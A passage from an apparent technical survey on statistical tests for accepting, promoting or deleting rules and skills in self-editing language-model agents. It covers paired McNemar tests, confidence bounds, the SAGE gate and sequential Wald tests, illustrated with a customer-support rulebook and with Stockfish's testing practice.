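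Different decisions can have different minimums. In SkillForge, a skill passes through trial, active, stable and retired states, and Ge and colleagues set separate minimums for trusting its success rate, promoting it, calling it stable, rewriting it and retiring it. Promotion from trial to active depends only on the number of uses. *HyperSkill* (2026) deletes an entry only if it has been retrieved enough times and has a low quality score. *From Memory to Skills* (2026) keeps new skills on probation until they have enough trials and a high enough smoothed success rate.

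A good record over many uses may not last. Ge and colleagues recorded 318 retirements of skills whose success rates had peaked at 67% on average and then fallen by 28 points. More than half of these skills had once qualified as stable. The team attributes the fall to the agent, whose underlying model was also in training, outgrowing the skills. That may well be true of many, but the winner's curse also inflates peaks, so some of the fall would have appeared even if the skills had stayed equally useful.

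### Counters without a gate

A system can collect counts without acting on them. OpenJarvis' *ace_optimizer* documentation shows a playbook entry that advises the agent to use exact fractions before rounding when it converts units, with counts of helpful=5 and harmful=0. Five uses without harm are still consistent with a harm rate of up to 45%, but the playbook software does not act on either count. According to *ACE*, a review of the code, the model that maintains the playbook can propose additions, updates, mergers and deletions, but the program carries out only the additions. An entry with more harmful marks than helpful ones therefore stays unless the program prunes it as a duplicate.

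In *When Rules Learn*, Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026) left deletion to a language model's judgement. Their agent writes rules for rewording searches of Chinese court cases, tests combinations of these rules and removes rules it judges ineffective. It deletes a rule only if the model answers in at least four of seven trials that some rule should go, and then picks the same rule in at least four of seven more. They prompt the model to be very cautious and to keep to about six rules.

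Models applied these instructions very differently. Qwen3-4B, a small model, ended with 37.8 rules on average, too many to search for good combinations. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-120b ended with 5.8, but it discarded some rules that scored almost as well as the best ones it kept, sometimes after too few experiments. The seven votes reduce the randomness in the model's judgement but add no evidence about the rule, because they all use the same test history. A minimum number of experiments per rule would at least have delayed the hasty deletions. The damage was limited, since the larger model's final rules found 61.6% of relevant cases on average in 700 held-out searches, compared with 60.9% for a combination of the three rules with the best individual scores.

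### What a success count leaves out

A long record can still mislead because it contains no cases in which the rule was absent. Consider two more lines in the support agent's rulebook:

| Rule | Tickets resolved with the rule | Tickets resolved without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 90% | 90% | None |
| Disputed charges | 40% | 20% | +20 points |

The first line is used on easy tickets and the second on hard ones. A gate that deletes lines below 45% would therefore keep the useless line and delete the useful one, and a higher minimum count would only make that outcome more certain.

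*Beyond Gain* (2026) cites an evaluation of 49 public software engineering skills that ran the same tasks with and without each skill. The pass rate did not improve for 39 of them. For 24 of those 39, the agent passed every task either way, so a success counter would have given these skills perfect scores.

Skills can also get credit for successes they did not contribute to. If the agent retrieves five skills and solves the task, SkillForge records a success for all five. Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, call this free-riding. *SkillsVote* (2026) assigns credit for each subtask instead of the whole task, which reduces the problem but still does not show what would have happened without the skill.

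### Before-and-after windows

A system can test a change on ordinary traffic by comparing the cases after it with those before. *Instruction-Level Weight Shaping* (Costa, 2025) does this with users' one-to-five-star ratings. After a session, a model proposes edits to the agent's instructions, and the system puts them into use immediately. It keeps an edit if the average rating over the next window of sessions is at least 0.05 stars higher than over the previous window and a one-sided Welch test gives p ≤ 0.05. (The Welch test compares two averages without assuming that the ratings in both windows vary equally.) If the edit fails, the model gets one chance to repair it, and the system restores the old instructions if it fails again. The second chance raises the risk of accepting a worthless edit from 5% to almost 10%.

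The test assumes that nothing else changed between the two windows. Suppose the support agent resolves 80% of easy tickets and 40% of hard ones. If half the tickets are easy in one week and three-quarters are easy the next, its success rate rises from 60% to 70% with no change to the rulebook. With 200 tickets in each week, this difference gives p ≈ 0.02, and any edit made in between would pass. Larger windows do not help, because they make the same shift in traffic more likely to produce a significant result. Regression to the mean adds a similar bias when an edit follows a run of bad sessions.

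Costa does not state the size of the window. If ratings have a standard deviation of one star, detecting a half-star improvement with 80% power takes about 50 ratings each before and after an edit, and detecting 0.05 stars takes about 4,900. The trial, in which Costa was the only operator, had about 300 support sessions and 80 updates to the instructions, or fewer than four sessions per update. With windows that short, an edit would need to raise the average by about 1.4 stars to reach significance. Costa also rolled back about a quarter of the early edits by hand. Monthly output rose from 50 tickets to 120, in about half the working hours, but that is also a before-and-after comparison for one person, and it is hard to know what the statistical gate contributed.

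### Switching a rule off at random

Random assignment deals with both easy cases and changing traffic. Zhu and colleagues have an agent attempt each task several times, and for every skill that the search selects, a separate random draw decides whether a given attempt includes it. The system compares success rates with and without the skill on the same task, then averages over tasks. Each comparison has a weight of n₁n₀/(n₁ + n₀), where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of attempts with and without the skill, so larger and more even splits count for more. For example:

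| Task | Successes with the skill | Successes without it | Difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | +50 points | 2 |
| Easy | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 0 | 1.5 |

The weighted average is +29 points. Pooling the attempts would give 9 out of 10 against 3 out of 6, a larger difference of 40 points, because the skill happened to be on more often for the easy task.

This system requires a minimum number of comparisons rather than uses, so a skill that the agent has used a hundred times but never worked without has no evidence about its effect. The system does not delete new skills until they reach the minimum. After that, it removes a skill as harmful only if the upper confidence bound on its effect is below zero. For skills that guide a whole task, it also tracks how often the agent succeeds without them, which helps show whether a skill with no benefit is bad advice or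 teaches something the model already knows. The complete system outperformed other methods on two agent benchmarks, but it trains the model at the same time, so those results do not isolate the effect of the gate.

Live traffic usually gives only one attempt per case, so a test that randomly switches a rule on and off needs many more uses. Detecting an improvement from 60% to 80% with 80% power takes about 62 uses with the rule and 62 without. If the rule fires in 4% of tickets, the test needs about 3,100 tickets, and half of the affected customers go without a helpful rule. Switching the rule off only one time in ten reduces the number who go without it from about 62 to about 40, but the test then needs about 10,000 tickets. Some rules, such as identity checks, should not be switched off for real customers.

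Testing on stored cases with one rule left out at a time avoids that problem. *Memory as Belief* (2026) uses this approach to divide credit among memories that an agent retrieved together, and Kovács and colleagues drop any rule whose removal does not lower the overall score. When two rules overlap, each looks useless while the other is in place, as with the safety rules that So and colleagues deleted. Deleting one and measuring again before considering the other keeps the system from removing both.

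### Rules that rarely fire

A minimum count favours rules that are used often. In *Learning Hierarchical Procedural Memory for LLM Agents* (2025), evidence accumulates fastest for a general navigation procedure because the agent uses it so often, and more slowly for heating and cooling procedures. If a line about stolen accounts applies to one ticket in 2,000, it takes 60,000 tickets to reach 30 uses. Requiring a minimum count for promotion will keep some rules like this out of the rulebook indefinitely, even if each error they prevent is very serious, although requiring one for deletion protects rare rules that are already there.

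The remedy is to collect or write cases in which the rule should apply. Suppose 4% of tickets are about damaged parcels, and the line about them turns 25% of those tickets from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong. The gain over all tickets is only 0.8 percentage points. Detecting it takes about 1,150 random tickets by the sample-size formula for paired comparisons, even if the line changes nothing on the other 96%. If the test uses only tickets about damaged parcels, about 40 are enough.

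Targeted cases measure a rule's benefit only where the developer expects it, so they should include near misses, such as parcels that are late but intact, to catch a rule that fires when it shouldn't. *RIZZ* (2026) argues that a rule in a playbook shared across kinds of work may help with one family of tasks and harm another, so promoting it everywhere should require evidence from several families. Thirty successes on damaged parcels would justify adding the rule for those tickets, but they wouldn't show that it is safe for billing questions.

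## Comparing old and new rules on the same examples

A paired comparison runs the old and new rules on the same examples. This takes more runs than a tally of uses, but it shows how the system would have done without the change. The refund line's 18 wins and 8 losses come from a paired comparison.

### Why pairing helps

Suppose the company had instead tested the incumbent on 200 tickets and the candidate on 200 different ones. If a ticket scores 1 when the agent resolves it and 0 otherwise, the score has variance p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. The variance of the difference between the two averages is the sum of their variances:

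0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 200 = 0.4675 / 200

The standard error is the square root of the variance, or 4.8 points. A gain of 5 points is only about one standard error, and luck alone would produce a gain that large about 15% of the time. For example, the candidate's sample may contain easier tickets.

When both rulebooks face the same tickets, an easy ticket raises both scores and cancels out of the difference. The variance of the difference for a single ticket is

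Var(candidate) + Var(incumbent) − 2 Cov(candidate, incumbent)

The covariance measures how much the two results rise and fall together. Both rulebooks resolved the same 112 of the 200 tickets, or 56%. If their results were unrelated, both would resolve 0.60 × 0.65 = 39%. The covariance is the difference, 0.17, and subtracting it twice lowers the variance from 0.4675 to 0.1275. The formula from the sample-size calculation, d − Δ², also gives 0.13 − 0.0025 = 0.1275.

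The standard error is now √(0.1275/200), or 2.5 points. The same 5-point gain is almost two standard errors (p ≈ 0.024), so it is now significant without any more tickets. Separate samples would need about 730 tickets for each rulebook to be as precise.

The number of questions a paired test saves depends on how strongly the results agree. Kotawala compared five open models in pairs on four benchmarks, for 40 comparisons. In every comparison, the paired test needed fewer questions than the usual formula for separate samples requires, by a factor of 1.33 to 5.39 (median 2.15). For the refund line, the factor is 3.7. Results from two rulebooks that differ by one line and run on the same model will usually agree more than results from two different models, unless the agent's results vary a lot from run to run.

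### Testing wins against losses

McNemar's test (1947) uses only the discordant pairs. If a change is worthless, each of these pairs is equally likely to be a win or a loss. With W wins and L losses, the exact one-sided version calculates the chance of getting at least W heads in W + L tosses of a fair coin. The gate accepts the candidate if this chance is at most α.

| Wins | Losses | Net gain | p |
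|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 8 | 10 | 0.038 |
| 17 | 9 | 8 | 0.084 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.063 |
| 100 | 99 | 1 | 0.50 |

The refund line passes at the 5% level, but it would have failed if one ticket had gone the other way. A record of 17 to 9 has the same net gain as 8 to 0 but is much weaker evidence, because 26 fair coin tosses produce at least eight more heads than tails far more often than eight tosses all land heads.

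No candidate can pass at the 5% level with fewer than five wins. This largely explains why the paired test of So and colleagues accepted a planted 7.5-point improvement only 8% of the time. On 40 tasks, 7.5 points is three tasks, and even three wins and no losses gives p = 0.125.

With 26 discordant pairs, the exact test requires 18 wins. A worthless change reaches that 3.8% of the time, so the test is slightly stricter than its stated 5% level. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed result and gives 0.026 for the refund line. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 examples, five versions of the paired test all had error rates within about one point of 5%. The exact version detected real differences 76% of the time at the median, compared with 79% for mid-p, so the choice seldom matters much. But on one benchmark of 10,042 questions, an approximate two-sided version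 gave p = 0.049 for the gap between two models, while the exact version gave 0.054. The declaration should therefore also specify the version of the test.

Some systems apply the same idea with a lower threshold. *Prompt2Skill* (2026) compares each candidate with the incumbent on a fresh batch and requires a standardised surplus of wins, z, of at least 1. If z is the usual (W − L)/√(W + L), the refund line would pass with 1.96 and a record of 5 wins to 3 losses would fail with 0.71. A worthless change with 26 discordant pairs would pass 16% of the time, well below the 42% under greedy acceptance but well above 5%. When several candidates qualify, the system takes the one with the largest net gain, so its overall risk of accepting a worthless change is higher still.

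The test also needs examples that the old rules got right, because the candidate can lose only on those. *Error-Driven Prompt Optimization for Arithmetic Reasoning* (2025) uses the exact McNemar test, with a threshold of 0.0625, but runs it only on questions that the old prompt got wrong. A new prompt could therefore pass even if it failed every question the old one got right. Chance recoveries would also count as wins, so rerunning the support agent's 80 failures with an unchanged rulebook would produce about 13 wins and no losses (p ≈ 0.0001). The method also requires the new prompt to correct at least half of the failures it targets, and this requirement screens out more weak prompts than the test does.

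### Graded scores

Many evaluators give marks instead of judging each reply right or wrong, and counting only wins and losses ignores the size of each difference. Suppose a judge gives marks out of 100 to replies on the same ten examples under both rulebooks, and the candidate's marks minus the old rulebook's are +12, +10, +9, +8, +7, +6, +5, +4, −3 and −2. Counting signs gives 8 wins and 2 losses, with p = 0.055, so the candidate narrowly fails.

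The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the order of the differences by size. It ranks them from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the losses. The two losses are the smallest differences, so their ranks add up to 1 + 2 = 3. Only 5 of the 1,024 ways to assign plus and minus signs to ten ranks give a total of 3 or less, so p = 0.005. A paired t-test uses the sizes themselves. It divides the average difference, 5.6 marks, by its standard error, 1.54, which gives t ≈ 3.6 and p ≈ 0.003.

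The two tests can disagree about harmful changes. If 18 replies gain 2 marks each and two lose 40 each, the average falls by 2.2 marks. The signed-rank test still gives p = 0.004 in favour of the candidate, because the two large losses count only as the two highest ranks. A gate meant to protect the average score therefore needs the t-test or the paired bootstrap.

The bootstrap redraws the sample of examples many times, with replacement, and recalculates the average difference each time. Each redraw has to keep an example's two scores together, or the benefit of pairing disappears. The gate accepts the candidate if at least 95% of the recalculated averages are above zero. Kotawala recommends the bootstrap for graded scores.

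### Repeated runs and related examples

Running each rulebook several times on every ticket gives more data, but each ticket still counts as only one independent observation. Suppose an agent always gives the same answer when it reruns a ticket under the same rulebook, and the candidate rulebook wins 5 tickets and loses 3. Running each ticket ten times turns this into 50 wins and 30 losses. A test that treats these as 80 independent pairs gives p ≈ 0.02 instead of 0.36, even though the repeats added no information. The correct procedure is to average each rulebook's results on each ticket, then compare the two averages ticket by ticket with one of the tests for graded scores.

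Averaging reduces only the run-to-run part of the noise. With K runs of each version per example, over n examples, the variance of the measured gain in Wang's analysis is

(variance between examples + run-to-run variance / K) / n

Suppose run-to-run variation accounts for 0.10 of the refund line's variance of 0.1275. Running each ticket four times reduces the total to 0.0275 + 0.025 = 0.0525, and the standard error falls from 2.5 to 1.6 points. More runs per ticket could not bring it below 1.2. Testing 800 different tickets once each would take the same number of runs and reduce the standard error to 1.3 points, so adding new tickets is better than repeating old ones when the company has them.

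Repeated runs help a good deal when run-to-run variation is the larger part of the noise, which Wang found was usually the case when comparing language models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models had to differ by 11 points for a significant result on separate samples. Pairing the results by problem reduced this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated runs reduced it to between 2 and 4.

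Related examples need the same treatment as repeated runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) asks each question in several paraphrases and resamples whole questions in its bootstrap, because paraphrases of one question tend to succeed or fail together. It also cites Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. *HERO* (2026), which optimises prompts for writing database queries and other programs, averages the paired improvements within each database or domain and bases its standard error mainly on the spread between those groups.

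*HERO* uses that standard error when choosing which candidates to test further, but not when deciding whether to accept one. It changes the prompt if the best candidate's average improvement is above 1 point. Candidates start with 50 examples, where a single net win adds 2 points to a plain average, so this margin is hardly stricter than greedy acceptance.

### A lower bound on the gain

McNemar's test shows whether there is an improvement but not how large it might be. A developer who will accept a longer rulebook only for a gain of at least 2 points can calculate a lower confidence bound on the gain and compare it with 2 instead of zero. The normal-approximation bound is the measured gain minus 1.645 standard errors. For the refund line, this is 5 − 1.645 × 2.5, or about 0.9 points. The line passes if the developer accepts any improvement but fails if the developer requires 2 points.

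This bound relies on the average being roughly normally distributed, which is a poor assumption when there are few discordant pairs. For example, three wins and no losses always put the bound above zero, whether the test used 20 tickets or 20,000. A worthless change that alters three outcomes has a 12.5% chance of winning all three, which is two and a half times the error rate the developer intended.

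Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested intervals of this kind on simulated results with known true values. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation.) For a single model and 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. In paired comparisons on small samples, both the normal and bootstrap intervals contained the true difference much less often than intended. Bayesian intervals that modelled the pairing did much better. These results don't conflict with Kotawala's, because Kotawala used 500 examples and Bowyer and colleagues used at most 100. A gate with a few dozen examples should use the exact test for right-or-wrong scores.

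Other bounds hold at any sample size without assuming a normal distribution. Hoeffding's inequality requires only independent examples and scores within a known range. Wu and colleagues give the version for paired differences, which lie between −1 and 1:

lower bound = measured gain − √(2 ln(1/α)/n)

With 200 tickets and α = 5%, the second term is 17 points and the lower bound is −12. Raising the bound above zero at the same measured gain would take about 2,400 tickets. The second term is so large because it allows for the most variable scores possible, so it would be the same if the two rulebooks disagreed on every ticket instead of 13% of them.

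Bernstein bounds take the variance into account. Bennett's inequality gives one for a known variance, and Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved a version that uses the variance V measured in the sample. They state it for scores between 0 and 1. Paired differences have twice that range, so the bound becomes

measured gain − √(2V ln(2/α)/n) − 14 ln(2/α) / (3(n − 1))

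The first correction shrinks when the two versions rarely disagree. The second is the price of having to estimate the variance, and it is steep in small samples. For the refund line, the bounds compare as follows:

| Bound | Value with 200 tickets | Tickets needed to rise above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +0.8 points | 140 |
| Bennett, if the variance were known | −2.2 points | 380 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −10.5 points | 940 |
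| Hoeffding | −12.3 points | 2,400 |

Estimating the variance lowers the bound from −2 to below −10. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes the loss from estimating the variance as relatively small, which is true for large samples but not here. A later refinement that the textbook mentions, which replaces n − 1 with n, raises the bound by less than a tenth of a point. With fewer than about 140 tickets, the empirical Bernstein bound would be lower than Hoeffding's.

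For right-or-wrong scores, the exact McNemar test has a guarantee at every sample size, and it accepts the refund line with 200 tickets. Hoeffding's guarantee is no stronger, so there is little reason to use twelve times as many tickets to get it. The bounds are more useful for graded scores. The normal bound is reasonable with several hundred examples and no rare, extreme differences. Empirical Bernstein suits thousands of examples on which the versions mostly agree, when the developer doesn't want to rely on a normal approximation. Hoeffding's bound is defensible when examples are very easy to generate, as in a simulator, or when the developer must fix the sample size before knowing anything about the variance. About 7,200 tickets guarantee at least 80% power for a true gain of 5 points, by the formula of Wu and colleagues, and about 3,000 would be enough at the refund line's level of disagreement.

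This way of approving changes is older than self-editing language agents. Wu and colleagues trace it partly to high-confidence policy improvement, a method by Thomas and colleagues (2015) for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The method gives probabilistic guarantees for changes, including repeated ones, to the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions.

All these tests and bounds assume that the gate evaluates the results only once, at the planned sample size, and that no earlier decision used the same examples.

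### Charging more for a loss than for a win

McNemar's test gives equal weight to wins and losses. A company may want to give losses more weight, since customers who used to get the right answer will notice when they no longer do. SAGE, the gate that Wang and colleagues designed for skill documents, multiplies each loss by a penalty λ of at least 1, so its weighted gain is W − λL.

The penalty changes the break-even point. If a share q of discordant pairs are wins, each pair contributes q − λ(1 − q) on average, which is positive only when q is above λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 the break-even share is one half, as in McNemar's test. With λ = 2 it is two-thirds. SAGE therefore replaces the fair coin with a coin that comes up heads with probability λ/(1 + λ), and calculates the chance of at least W heads in W + L tosses. It accepts a candidate only if all three of these conditions hold:

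- The weighted gain, W − λL, is above zero.
- The chance calculated with the weighted coin is below α.
- The candidate breaks no more than a fraction τ of the examples that the incumbent solved.

With λ = 2, the refund line has a weighted gain of 18 − 16 = 2, so it meets the first condition. But a coin that lands heads two-thirds of the time gives 18 or more heads in 26 tosses 48% of the time. SAGE would reject the line and keep the old rulebook. The penalty raises the requirements quickly:

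| λ | Break-even share | Wins needed if there are no losses | Wins needed among 26 discordant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 | 18 |
| 2 | 67% | 8 | 22 |
| 3 | 75% | 11 | 24 |

Under the third condition, a cap of 5% would reject the refund line even with λ = 1, because the line breaks 8 of the 120 tickets that the incumbent resolved, or 6.7%. Unlike the second condition, the cap does not account for noise. If the agent has an even chance on each of 52 tickets, a second run of the unchanged rulebook will "break" about 13 of 120 tickets, or 11%. A developer should measure this rate before choosing τ.

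SAGE's printed formula also needs correcting before use, from "more than W" to "at least W". The printed version would give the refund line with λ = 1 a p-value of 0.014 instead of 0.038, and it would accept a candidate with a single win and no losses because p would be 0.

Wang and colleagues tested the gate in SkillOpt, replacing its usual greedy acceptance. They kept the proposer the same and gave both gates equal numbers of proposals and equal token budgets. The trial covered five benchmarks (research-level mathematics, spreadsheets, question answering from search results, office documents, and household tasks in a text-based simulation) and four models, for 20 settings. The regression rate is the share of already solved examples that an accepted edit breaks. Averaged over the four models, the results were:

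| Benchmark | Regression rate, greedy | Regression rate, SAGE | Final score, greedy | Final score, paired criterion only | Final score, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath | 34.8% | 0% | 36.9 | 49.2 | 52.3 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 17.4% | 0% | 51.7 | 53.1 | 54.3 |
| SearchQA | 4.0% | 2.5% | 77.2 | 81.0 | 83.2 |
| OfficeQA | 41.5% | 0% | 39.4 | 48.3 | 52.2 |
| ALFWorld | 5.9% | 2.9% | 67.7 | 72.1 | 74.5 |

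SAGE had the lower regression rate in 19 of 20 settings and tied in the other, GLM-5.2 on SearchQA. It had the highest final score in all 20, averaging 8.7 points more than greedy acceptance. The paired criterion, which compares wins with penalised losses, accounted for 6.2 of those points, and adding a significance test accounted for the other 2.5.

These are large gains for a change that only makes the gate stricter. SAGE would never accept a candidate that greedy acceptance would reject in the same position, so the improvement must come from avoiding bad edits and from the better proposals that follow. Wang and colleagues argue that the benefit grows with the risk of regressions. LiveMath and OfficeQA fit that account, but the other benchmarks fit it less well, so preventing regressions is probably not the whole explanation. On SpreadsheetBench, SAGE cut the regression rate from 17% to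 zero and gained 2.6 points, while on SearchQA it cut the rate by only 1.5 points and gained 6.0.

Wang and colleagues tuned λ, α and τ on held-out data but don't report which values produced these results, so a developer can't copy the settings. They recommend a stricter α for noisier tasks. They acknowledge that the method needs right-or-wrong scores and can miss small but consistent improvements because it ignores their size. They also acknowledge that its guarantee covers one comparison at a time, while the run reuses the same validation examples. All five benchmarks were text-only.

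### Protecting every group of examples

An average over all examples, even a weighted one, can still hide a decline in one kind of case. A gate that forbids any decline in any group would prevent this, but noise makes it very hard to pass. Suppose the 200 tickets are split into five categories of 40, and 13% of outcomes change between two runs of the same rulebook. Each category's score then has about a 59% chance of not falling. The chance that none of the five scores falls is 0.59⁵, or about 7%, so the gate would reject an unchanged rulebook about 93% of the time.

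Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, tried a zero-tolerance gate of this kind. They used three automatic prompt optimisers to raise accuracy on question-answering tasks and checked whether the new prompts still met other requirements, such as citing valid sources and keeping answers short. The gate accepted a new prompt only if violations did not outnumber repairs on any requirement. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents, it rejected all 21 candidates. Accuracy stayed at about 19%, while the prompts the optimisers chose without the gate reached 41 to 54%. In three runs, the original prompt failed the gate by one or two examples when tested against itself.

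Most of the rejections did reflect real failures, though they had little to do with citations or length. The new prompts led the model to reason before answering, and in 14 to 47% of replies it reached the 200-token limit before giving an answer. The scoring counted a missing answer as violating every content requirement. When Han and Kim raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, the same prompts had almost no net regressions on these requirements, and accuracy rose to between 55 and 64%. A gate that only accepts or rejects prompts cannot show that the token limit is what needs to change.

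*Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (2026) lets teams of agents revise both their skills and the way they divide up work, and it tests each change on 20 problems. A new skill must be clearly better than the old one, which means about two more successes. The burden of proof is reversed for a reorganisation, which stands unless the team has at least two fewer successes. Both tests use α = 30%, because rerunning the same team changes the outcome on about a third of the problems. At that level of noise, if each version were run once, a skill that adds nothing would pass about 28% of the time, and a reorganisation that makes the team solve two fewer problems in 20 on average would survive about 42% of the time. The rule for reorganisations therefore makes sense only for changes that the developer has some other reason to want.

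He and Liu (2026), in *ReForge*, could afford to protect every group because they had a simulator. Their system improves video streaming, where software must keep choosing a picture quality that the connection can support. Five existing algorithms make these choices, and a language model rewrites the short list of rules that decides which algorithm is in charge. The quality score rewards high resolution and subtracts penalties for stalls and abrupt changes. A rewrite has to meet two conditions:

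- The average score over all the networks served so far rises by at least 0.01.
- No network falls more than 0.01 below the best score that any deployed version has reached on it.

The test here is a fixed margin rather than a significance test, and such a small margin requires very precise measurements. Each network's score is an average over 8,192 simulated episodes, but a single algorithm's score still varies by 0.026 between random seeds. The simulator can replay every episode exactly, with the same connection speeds and random delays, so most of that variation cancels when the old and new rules face identical episodes. The support agent's runs cannot be matched this closely because its random word choices are hard to hold fixed when the prompt changes.

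The second condition compares a rewrite's score with the best past score instead of the incumbent's. If it used the incumbent's score, twelve accepted rewrites could each lower a network's score by just under 0.01, for a total drop of nearly 0.12.

The system started with five groups of mobile and broadband connections, and four new networks arrived one at a time. Over three repetitions, the gate accepted 12 of 40 rewrites. The average score on separate test data rose from 1.43 to 1.79, compared with 1.66 for the best single algorithm and 1.86 for choosing the best algorithm on each network. The average score on the five original groups barely changed, from 1.583 to 1.581. Four of the rejected rewrites would have lowered the score on an earlier network by more than the margin.

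The conditions also blocked useful changes. At two of the arrivals in one repetition, every rewrite added a rule that helped only one fast 5G network. The average gain over all the networks was too small, so the gate rejected all four attempts. It accepted the rule later, when the language model combined it with improvements for two other networks. He and Liu also tried a small neural network in place of the written rules. Retraining changed its choices everywhere, so the gate rejected all 24 versions and the neural network's score stayed at 1.50. Without the gate, the score ended slightly higher, at 1.52, but the score on the original networks fell from 1.55 to 1.44.

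There is less evidence about new networks than the number of episodes suggests. For each new network, the system recorded 16 episodes and replayed each one 512 times with different delays. The replays average out the random delays, but they provide no evidence about connection conditions that the 16 recordings missed.

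## Tests that stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough

McNemar's test and the confidence bounds require the developer to fix the sample size in advance, so the company has to test all 200 tickets even if the candidate wins the first ten discordant pairs. A sequential test could stop after those ten pairs, but it needs a stricter standard of evidence, because checking an ordinary test repeatedly raises the chance of accepting a change that doesn't help.

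### Checking an ordinary test again and again

Suppose the company runs the exact McNemar test after every discordant pair and accepts the candidate as soon as p is 0.05 or less. The earliest it can accept is after five straight wins, which give p = 0.031. A worthless change wins the first five pairs with probability 1/32, or 3.1%. The next passing score is 7 wins and 1 loss, with p = 0.035. A change that has not already passed can reach this score only if its loss came among the first five pairs, which happens in 5 of the 256 possible orders, or 2.0% of the time. The chance of accepting a worthless change is therefore 5.1% after eight pairs. By the 26th pair it is 11.7%, compared with 3.8% for a single test after 26 pairs.

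The same problem is well known in medicine. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, reports that a two-sided test at the 5% level has an 8% chance of a false alarm with two checks, 14% with five, 19% with ten, 25% with twenty and 100% with unlimited checks. Pocock's remedy is a stricter level for each check, such as about 1% for ten checks, but the developer has to choose the number of checks beforehand. An automated loop that adds tickets whenever a result is almost significant doesn't set that number in advance.

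### Wald's test

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) presents the sequential probability ratio test, which is designed for continuous checking. The developer names two possibilities, for example that the change is worthless and wins half of its discordant pairs, or that it is good and wins three-quarters of them. The test then tracks the probability of the results if the change is good, divided by their probability if it is worthless. This ratio starts at 1. Each win multiplies it by 0.75/0.50 = 1.5, and each loss multiplies it by 0.25/0.50 = 0.5.

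The test accepts the candidate when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and rejects it when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α), where β is the chance of missing a good change. The test continues while the ratio is between these limits. With α = 5% and β = 20%, the limits are 16 and 0.21, so seven straight wins are enough to accept a candidate and three straight losses to reject it. These limits keep the two error rates close to α and β.

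By the standard approximations, this test takes about 15 discordant pairs on average if the change is good and about 9 if it is worthless. The true averages are slightly higher, because the ratio tends to jump past a limit instead of landing on it. An exact test with a fixed sample size needs 23 pairs for the same error rates. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average in either case. The test can take much longer if the change is between these two possibilities, because the ratio then hardly drifts in either direction.

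### Planning rules and chess engines

AI researchers were using sequential tests on learned rules long before language models could edit prompts. In *COMPOSER*, Gratch and DeJong (1992) worked with PRODIGY, a planning program that searched for sequences of actions to reach a goal. PRODIGY learned control rules for which options to skip. A rule saves search time when it applies, but checking its conditions also takes time. PRODIGY's original method estimated a rule's savings from a single example and ignored interactions between rules. The learned rules sometimes made PRODIGY ten times slower than it was without learning.

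COMPOSER solves each training problem with the current rules and records which parts of the search each candidate rule would have avoided. A rule's gain on a problem is the time spent on those parts minus the time spent checking the rule's conditions. This gives a paired comparison without a second run. After each problem, COMPOSER discards candidates that are significantly harmful and adopts the best one that is significantly helpful. After adopting a rule, it discards the statistics on the remaining candidates, because they describe gains over the old set of rules.

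Gratch and DeJong used a stopping rule from a 1969 paper by Nádas instead of Wald's test. It ends the test once the average gain is a fixed number of standard errors above or below zero, which is close to the repeated checking described above. Given enough problems, a rule with no effect would always cross one of the two limits, and COMPOSER would adopt it about half the time. Gratch and DeJong describe their confidence level as approximate, and using only 100 training problems limited how much the repeated checking raised the error rate.

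Experiments in three artificial planning domains, each repeated eight times, compared COMPOSER with other methods at 90% confidence. COMPOSER produced the fastest planner in every domain. In one domain no rule seemed to help, and COMPOSER correctly adopted none, while three methods without a statistical test kept a rule that slowed the planner down. A fifth method, PALO, used bounds that guarantee the error rate and adopted nothing in any domain within 100 problems. PALO beat COMPOSER in one domain when given far more examples. The support agent's developers face the same choice between an approximate test and Hoeffding's bound.

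The developers of Stockfish, a free chess engine that is among the strongest in the world, use a generalised version of Wald's test for nearly every change to how it plays. Volunteers propose changes to the code, and a network of computers plays the new version against the current one. According to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, an ordinary change has to pass at two speeds, first with 10 seconds per player plus a tenth of a second per move, then with six times as long. Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* gives the two possibilities that each stage compares, in points on a version of the Elo rating scale:

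| Type of change | Fast games | Slow games |
|---|---|---|
| New feature or adjustment | 0 or 2 | 0.5 or 2.5 |
| Simplification of the code | −1.75 or 0.25 | −1.75 or 0.25 |

These differences are tiny. On the ordinary Elo scale, a 2-point advantage means scoring 50.3% instead of 50%. With Stockfish's version of the scale, a test's expected length doesn't depend on how often games are drawn, as *Fishtest Mathematics* explains. The test also scores games in pairs, with five possible results per pair, so it needs substantially fewer games.

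Both error rates are 5%, so each stage ends when the evidence reaches about 19 to 1 in either direction. A worthless change would pass both stages at most about once in 400 attempts, since each stage uses new games. The developers require less proof for simplifications because shorter code is valuable in itself. In one example from Stockfish's guide, they removed part of the code that evaluates positions. The simpler version won 10,234 fast games and lost 10,021, then won 24,686 slow games and lost 24,547. These narrow margins would not prove an improvement, but they were enough evidence against a meaningful loss. A company could apply the same standard to deletions that shorten its rulebook.

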